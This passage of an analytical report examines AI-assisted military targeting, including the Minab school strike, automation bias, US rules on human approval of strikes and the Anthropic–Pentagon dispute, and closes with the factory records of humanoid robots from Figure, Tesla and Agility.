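It flags 18,000 fighters and 49,000 other people, because 5% of 980,000 is much more than 90% of 20,000. Only 18,000 of the 67,000 people on the list, or about 27%, are fighters. In general, if fighters make up a share p of the population, and the system flags a share s of them and a share f of everyone else, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

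sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

With these numbers, it is 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27%. If there were 30,000 fighters, Israel's estimate for Hamas, it would still be only 36%.

The maker could nevertheless advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,000 of the million adults correctly. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate by the same measure, though it would find no fighters. For nine in ten people on the list to be fighters, the system could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the 980,000 non-fighters, or about one in 490. Users can raise the share of fighters on the list by requiring a higher score, but they will then miss more fighters. If a stricter setting flagged 60% of fighters and 0.5% of non-fighters, the list would have 12,000 fighters and 4,900 non-fighters, so 71% of the people on it would be fighters.

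Some further checks can help much more. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a human source confirms 90% of the real fighters on the list and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Suppose also that all the fighters are men and half of the people wrongly flagged are women.

| Check after the software | Fighters left | Others left | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
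| The person is male | 18,000 | 24,500 | 42% |
| One human source | 16,200 | 2,450 | 87% |
| Two human sources | 14,580 | about 120 | 99% |

The last two rows assume that the software and the sources make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes will often be related. A man who shares a flat and a phone with a brother in Hamas could get a high score from the software, and a neighbour might suspect him for the same reason. The second source would then rule out fewer innocent people than the table suggests.

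False alarms can also outnumber real targets when the software is looking for a rare vehicle. If an area has ten missile launchers and 10,000 ordinary lorries, a program that mistakes only 1% of the lorries for launchers will produce 100 false alarms. Maven's 60% rate for tanks doesn't measure how often it makes such mistakes, so we can't use it to work out how many of the yellow boxes on an officer's screen contain a real target.

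## Do people catch the errors of targeting software?

Armies rely on people to remove false alarms and other mistakes from a target list before anyone fires. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, the list included a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. None of the intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who had a chance to remove the school did so.

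Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Their account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is incomplete because they faced limits on what they could share.

The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report by late October. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon called it ongoing. The inquiry's status could matter because a House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to a committee.

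### How the school stayed on the list

The school stands on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A 2018 satellite picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings at the school.

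In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them. But the analyst's digital tool was not connected to the main targeting database, as The Decoder also reports. The database continued to label the site a Revolutionary Guard facility for the next seven years.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports, citing the New York Times, that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the school's walls and playground. The pictures may have been older than that or too coarse, or nobody may have recognised the building as a school. In the last case, newer pictures would not have been enough unless someone had also looked for signs of civilian use.

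In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, and the software listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

The site then went through the usual human reviews. Confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes the software, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

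No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site. Hegseth had cut the teams that do this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Senior officers had advised against the cuts, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Senators complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the Pentagon had also removed such specialists from the teams that develop targets. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, replied at a hearing that the nine people who left its team still work on reducing civilian casualties, as AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports.

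The specialists' review had become routine but was never mandatory, and the officials did not know whether it would have saved the school. But while most reviewers check whether a target is military, these specialists map who lives, works and studies around it.

### How many people died

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, by Bloomberg's account. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) counts three on the compound.

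There is no final death toll. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

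Other figures are higher. Iranian state media gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) puts the number at 175 or more, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts it at about 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist said that every figure then available came from the Iranian authorities. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and nearly matches the UN's, so it is probably close to the true number, unless the mission relied on the same records.

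### The UN's finding and the American response

In September 2026, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base next door. In its view, the Americans knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly, but it did not conclude that they knew the building was a school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

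The mission gives a different cause than Bloomberg does. It says the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. A tip about a person can go out of date within hours, whereas the building had been mislabeled for years. Both errors may have contributed, since the old label could have made the tip more believable. But if the tip was decisive, correcting the database might not have prevented the strike.

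According to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* (2026), Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes. Both statements could be true if the missile site was elsewhere in the compound, but that would not make the school a lawful target.

The White House dismissed the UN report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The administration had at first blamed Iran, until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. According to Zee News, Cooper said in May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

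### Would it have happened without AI?

Former military officials blamed people for the deadly strike on an Iranian school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The targeted compound was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and analysts had missed or failed to record public information about the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a program could have compared satellite pictures or searched the internet.

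That article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied too much on Maven. The argument about what AI could have done still seems right, but it is an odd defence of how Central Command used AI, because apparently nobody had set Maven up to check whether a building on the list was a school.

The failures that the officials described depend on AI to different degrees.

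| Failure | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|
| The database kept the old military label | Yes, since analysts had applied it years earlier |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Yes, since the two systems had no connection |
| Staff had only days to assess over 1,000 targets | Partly, since politicians set the schedule but software made it look feasible |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Yes, since the Pentagon had cut the teams and left them out of planning |
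| Staff expected software to flag old intelligence | No |

American forces have made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have ruled out the target still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer questioned the target before the strike but failed to stop it.

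The bad record came from people, and it alone could have led to the strike. But software probably made the strike more likely. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many targets on the first day, staff might have prepared only about 100 without it. The school might not have been among them, although the priority given to the Revolutionary Guard's navy makes this uncertain. A shorter list would also have left more time for each target.

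One school among 1,000 targets would be an error rate of 0.1%, but there may have been other errors. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day, but Central Command denies carrying it out. In May, Cooper said that the command had not investigated any other allegations of civilian harm, according to Medill.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can make people act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. The officials' account of Minab suggests that the second happened there.

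Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched working gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed to give a prompt. Students with the computer responded to only 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events.

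In the more recent *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide whether to fire a missile. After they decided, a robot gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, but when it contradicted their decisions, people reversed them in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, while their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

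The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a headquarters. They also had only a fleeting memory to check the robot's answer against. An analyst with a clear, recent picture of a playground should be harder to sway, but one with only an old record would be in much the same position as the participants.

People's experience with AI also seems to matter. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that training might help, but the experiment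 did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Soldiers have made such errors in war too. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. In automatic mode it can fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

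On 23 March 2003, a Patriot classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an enemy radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification signal did not get through, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men on board. The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad and that the Army trained crews to react fast and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment had also not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of what was in the air. If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

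On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the commander had ordered the crew only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Crews who had learned to trust the system were poorly prepared to catch such errors.

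### What a real check needs

The staff who reviewed the Minab site had days, while the Tornado crew had about a minute. If a proper check of a building takes an hour, including comparing old and new satellite pictures and searching the internet, 50 analysts could check a thousand targets in 20 hours each. That is a modest effort for a side that chooses when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify when targets are planned in advance than when forces are responding to an attack.

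Reviewers often can't spend an hour on a decision about a moving target. The Army's goal would allow 72 seconds per decision. In that time, a reviewer can read a short summary and notice an obvious contradiction, but can do little to check whether the summary is true.

More time would not help reviewers who have only the record they are checking. Suppose five people review a target, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that it is a school. If they work from different evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all trust the same database entry, that chance stays close to 70%. This may be why so many stages of review failed at Minab.

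A reviewer therefore needs evidence that does not come from the original record, and a reason to look at it. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if something looks wrong, ask for software to compare satellite pictures for changes. But reviewers who believe the old label have little reason to ask. The software would be more useful if it compared pictures of every target and sent the results to someone whose job was to argue against the strike.

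### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Since Minab, Palantir has given Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many invalid targets the functions missed or how many valid ones they flagged.

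Such software could save a lot of time even if it raised many false alarms. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags four of them along with 5% of the valid ones. Analysts would have about 54 flagged targets to examine, and a small staff could spend an hour on each.

The fifth bad target would be the problem. If staff take the absence of a flag to mean that a target is safe, they may check it less carefully than before, as Skitka's students did with their gauges. If the software catches a share s of the bad targets, and people catch a share r of those it misses, the share they catch together is

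1 − (1 − s)(1 − r).

Suppose people working alone would catch 60%.

| Software catches | People catch, of the rest | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |

In the last row, the software catches half of the bad targets, but the staff become so careless that the staff and software together do worse than people would alone. A good checker is worth having even if it makes people somewhat careless, but a mediocre one may not be.

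The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has also begun developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, and it has lost staff and scrapped a database of records on civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). Those records would have helped identify which kinds of mistakes the new checks miss.

The military could measure how well reviewers catch targeting errors without waiting for another disaster. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see how many the screeners notice. Central Command could add schools and clinics falsely labeled as military sites to the target lists it uses for exercises, then count how many the reviewers miss.

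## Why do people still approve strikes?

People still approve most strikes partly because software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, performs poorly in fog or against new camouflage, and repeats any mistakes in its database. But armies have for decades let machines fire at incoming missiles and air-defence radars without approval, and software could probably attack a truck on an open road without approval today. Where a person must still approve an attack like that, the reason is largely policy, and the United States is revising its policy.

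### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not define the phrase. When the military need is urgent, the deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior officials' review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review. Tan takes the directive to mean that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy such weapons for offence. No public report contradicts this, but Tan adds that the department has never directly said so.

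Pentagon officials describe a stricter rule than the one in the 2023 directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says that, under the directive, "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive contains no such requirement, and officials decide which decisions are "critical".

The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well be true, since the department may not count older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which follow fixed rules, as AI. But the statement describes only current practice and does not commit the department to continuing it.

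Other safeguards are less binding. The Pentagon has six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of 10 AI projects, told KJZZ that people understood the principles were important but that they weren't rules. Officials on four of the projects said the projects' requirements did not align with the principles. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

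### The April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg saw a copy, and NDTV carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, but a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

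The first change would put a person on the loop, and the second might remove the person entirely. The doctrine doesn't order either change. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any. For now, it may mainly affect what the armed forces expect to buy and train for.

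### A directive due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new version. It may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rules on human judgment have changed until it publishes something.

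The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what to expect. The White House wants "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and a yearly review of the directive. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum neither requires a person to approve each strike nor directs the Pentagon to stop asking for approval.

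Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the revision was not a major concern because the military will want reliable weapons. Horowitz would still like Congress to write the human role into law.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets, which investigators of alleged autonomous attacks usually lack. The bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it might be enough for an operator to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

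The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The Senate text may get another chance, though. Jack Reed, one of two senators behind the bill that supplied much of its wording, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public dispute over human approval has been between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a contract. The Pentagon used Anthropic's language model, Claude, alongside Maven. Anthropic allowed many military uses but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected the resulting contract terms in February.

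Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's statement that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to improve them.

The Pentagon complained that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. It did not publicly argue that Claude was ready to run a weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted "to personally control" the military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Amodei accepted in his statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But withholding a product for one purpose still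 limits the department's options, at least until it finds another supplier.

Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. The courts have split, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In August a California judge threw out one designation because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its contract in good faith. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It found that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to block authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

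Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

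NSPM-11 has made the Pentagon's position general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that troops depend on. The worry that software could block a task during a battle is reasonable, but the requirement also removes a possible outside check on what the military does with AI.

A military can refuse a supplier's veto and still keep strict rules of its own. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. In November, the Pentagon's Emil Michael insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

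Anthropic's refusal alone could not have kept humans approving strikes. The Pentagon still has models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Michael said giving up Claude wasn't hard. Small attack drones such as the Russian V2U don't need a large language model.

### Ukraine, China and the talks in Geneva

Ukraine says that a person chooses the target and orders the attack. The reported test of a fully autonomous system in Crimea suggests that this policy has exceptions, and a government fighting for survival could widen them quickly.

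The United States and China may have agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks included it. "Involved" could mean approving every strike or switching on a swarm and watching it. In November 2024, the two countries had made a narrower but clearer agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

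Wider talks ended in Geneva on 21 November. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to a Newsweek report relayed in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

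The convention works by consensus, so any of those three countries can block a treaty in 2028 as well. Supporters could instead negotiate one outside the convention. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty without the main producers would not bind them, though it might make such weapons harder to sell or to use openly.

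Even the Red Cross does not ask for a person to approve every attack. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Those rules would ban the quadcopters that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, but would probably allow a Phalanx gun.

### The case for removing approval

The argument for autonomy is easy to accept in defence because incoming weapons move so fast. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last mile to a ship in about five seconds, which is too little time for a person to make a useful decision.

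On land, an army could replace nearly all its drone pilots with software and still have a person approve each target, because approving a target takes much less work than flying a drone. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a target, and a reviewer spends 72 seconds on each one, the pace implied by the US Army's goal for targeting teams. That is 20 hours of work, so 60 reviewers could finish in 20 minutes. Flying the same drones by hand, all at once, would take about 4,000 people. Some targets would escape before a reviewer got to them, and a 72-second check is shallow.

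Jamming is the better argument for letting software choose targets, because human approval requires a working link. Terminal guidance solves the problem only if the pilot has seen and marked the target before the link fails. A drone hunting a mobile missile launcher 100 km behind the front may lose contact long before it finds the launcher. Its owner can use it only against fixed targets, look for a link that survives jamming, such as a satellite terminal, or let the software choose. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents.

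Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing, since the United States will have to respond to their new capabilities. If Russian drones can attack through jamming and Ukrainian ones can't, Ukraine is at a disadvantage. But building a copy of Russia's V2U would not protect Ukraine from V2U attacks. The direct defense is an interceptor that can attack other drones quickly, and a machine that targets only uncrewed aircraft raises far fewer objections than one that targets people.

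### The case for keeping it

People still approve strikes because they may notice what the software can't. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but may look much like one who is still fighting. A reviewer with a clear image might see the difference, and can also ask another drone's crew for a closer look.

Human approval is especially useful against repeated errors. If a recognition program mistakes a common type of school minibus for a military van, then without human approval, many drones may strike before anyone discovers the error. With approval, even if each reviewer has just a 30% chance of spotting the error, the chance that the first ten all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This assumes that the reviewers judge independently and that whoever notices the error can halt the other attacks.

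Human approval also limits what leaders can do. A government that wants to kill many people needs others to agree to take part, and some may refuse or talk about it afterwards. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it "easier for you to go to war". Software that selects targets on its own would remove some of the people who could object, though somebody would still have to launch the weapons.

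These arguments are weaker if the approval is only a formality. Several stages of human review did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. A rule that requires someone to click "approve", but doesn't require time for review or independent evidence, may mainly determine who gets blamed. That is a reason to improve the check, particularly for buildings and people, where the software is weakest and mistakes are worst. Human approval adds less when the target is a missile launcher in an empty field, and jamming makes it harder to get, so armies will probably drop it there first.

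## What work do general-purpose robots do outside demonstrations?

Factory work is a hard test for a general-purpose robot. A car factory may have to stop its line if a robot puts one part in the wrong place, whereas armies can tolerate many misses from a cheap drone. Few companies have published results from factory work. The most detailed come from the American company Figure, whose humanoid Figure 02 worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025.

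### Three metal parts per car

Figure 02 did one job at BMW, which was loading sheet-metal parts for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it took the parts from racks or bins and put three of them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in place. The robot had two seconds to place each part within 5 mm of the right position. Ordinary industrial robots then welded the parts.

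The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW Group (2026) says the robot supported production for ten. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is only 125 shifts, or about 25 working weeks, so the robots were not loading parts for much of that time.

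At three parts per car, the totals work out to about 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds over 1,250 hours of runtime. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robots may still have kept up with the line, because the runtime may include tests and waiting for the next car.

In its report, Figure says it aimed for the robots to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no interventions, meaning that nobody would have to pause or reset a robot. Some accounts present the 99% target as a result, but Assembly Magazine points out that the company did not share data on how well the robots met these goals. Figure writes that it learned from "every intervention logged", so people did step in, but it doesn't say how often, or how many engineers looked after the robots.

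The second target is much harder to meet than the first. With 30,000 cycles in 125 shifts, each shift averaged 240 cycles. A robot that got exactly 99% of them right would fail two or three times a shift and have about a 9% chance (0.99²⁴⁰) of completing a shift without a failure. To complete nine shifts in ten without a failure, it could fail only about once in 2,300 cycles. These calculations assume that failures are independent. A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again could meet the second target with a higher failure rate.

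Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" overall but gives no number. The forearm, which has to fit three directions of movement into a small space that easily overheats, broke most often. Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* says that to fix this, the company removed a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist, and now connects the two directly.

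On the five-step scale of evidence, this is use in the field, since the parts went into cars that BMW sold. It is good evidence that a humanoid can repeat one job for months, but much weaker evidence of general ability, because the robots always walked around the same racks and fixture. Figure estimates that they took about 1.2 million steps, which works out to about 40 short steps and 11 metres of walking per car.

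### What Figure 03 has done

Figure 02 produced these results, though news reports sometimes attribute them to the next model, Figure 03. *Figure 03 at BMW* (Nestler, 2026) wrongly credits Figure 03 with the 1,250 hours and gives an incorrect success rate of 99%. Figure 02 had also done BMW's first trial, a test of several weeks that BMW Group announced in 2024.

BMW announced Figure 03's work at Spartanburg on 25 June 2026. The new job is called sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them in the slots of a trolley in the order workers further down the line need them. This is harder than loading a fixture because the parts lie at different angles and may cover one another. The robot also has to pull a heavy cart on caster wheels.

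Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes Figure 03's parts sequencing at the BMW plant as its "first demonstration" in a logistics job there. The company gives no hours, part counts or failure rates. For now, the work is a manufacturer's demonstration at a customer's site, one or two steps short of what Figure 02 achieved with an easier task.

BMW is also trying a different robot, AEON, in Leipzig. It has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels, and users can swap its hands for grippers or scanners. BMW tested it there in December 2025 and planned to pilot it in assembling batteries and making components from the summer of 2026.

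### Tesla's robots stay at Tesla

Tesla has much bigger plans for its humanoid, Optimus, but has published less about the robot's work. Tesla was still building the production line in Fremont, California, when it reported its results for the second quarter of 2026, and the line was running by October. In a letter quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla told shareholders that its robots were "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured".

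Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has made (Tesla Mag, *Optimus*, 2026). The best estimate comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August (cited in Lambert, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, 2026). Managers reportedly wanted to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

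Most of these robots do no productive work. Tesla uses them for testing, training and collecting data. The ones in its factories stay in closely controlled areas under human supervision, and engineers have programmed them for specific tasks. They are not general-purpose robots, though the hardware might one day support one.

Tesla's next stage is the Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks and supply data for the next version of their software. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first robots from the line will go there before they work in Tesla's own plants. At 300 robots a week, Tesla would need about eight months to build the first 10,000.

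On Tesla's October call with investors, chief executive Elon Musk acknowledged remaining problems with Optimus. The worst is the hand, whose fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but survive constant wear without healing as skin does. Some custom gears are still unreliable, the AI needs more work, and Tesla must ensure that a robot does not wear out after a month of use, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) also lists a shortage of rare-earth magnets from China.

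Musk now expects Tesla to deliver robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, though in January 2025 he expected this in the second half of 2026. The eventual goal is 20,000 robots a week, which Musk thinks will take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach. Tesla has said that its manufacturing process suits a commercial product, while The Information reports that the version now in production is not the one Tesla plans to sell. Both may be right, since a working production line can switch to a better robot hand.

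Musk also promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, and complained that rivals' robots only run scripted routines. The complaint is fair, but the video would still be a demonstration by Tesla. Optimus has reached mass production before anyone outside the company could find out whether it is useful.

### Boxes in Georgia

Agility Robotics has gone further than Tesla in supplying robots to customers, though with far fewer robots. Its humanoid, Digit, has worked since 2024 at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit takes plastic boxes from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor belt. GXO pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them.

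In November 2025 Agility announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at a customer's warehouse. Over about 17 months of five-day weeks, that is roughly 270 a day. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would finish that many in an hour and a half. The robots may have run for only part of each day, so the total doesn't show how fast they work, but it suggests that after more than a year they were doing a small part of the warehouse's work. The customer pays to use Digit for this one task, in an area that people stay out of while the robot is working.

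Boston Dynamics, owned by the carmaker Hyundai, has made impressive videos of its humanoid, Atlas, for over a decade. In January 2026 it presented a version for sale and said that the year's whole output would go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. The Associated Press reported that an engineer steered Atlas by remote control at the presentation, but the company says the robot will work by itself in factories. Hyundai plans to have Atlas sort car parts at its plant in Georgia from 2028. Lambert thinks that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla. That may be true of the robots' abilities, but Atlas's factory work has not progressed beyond announcements and demonstrations.

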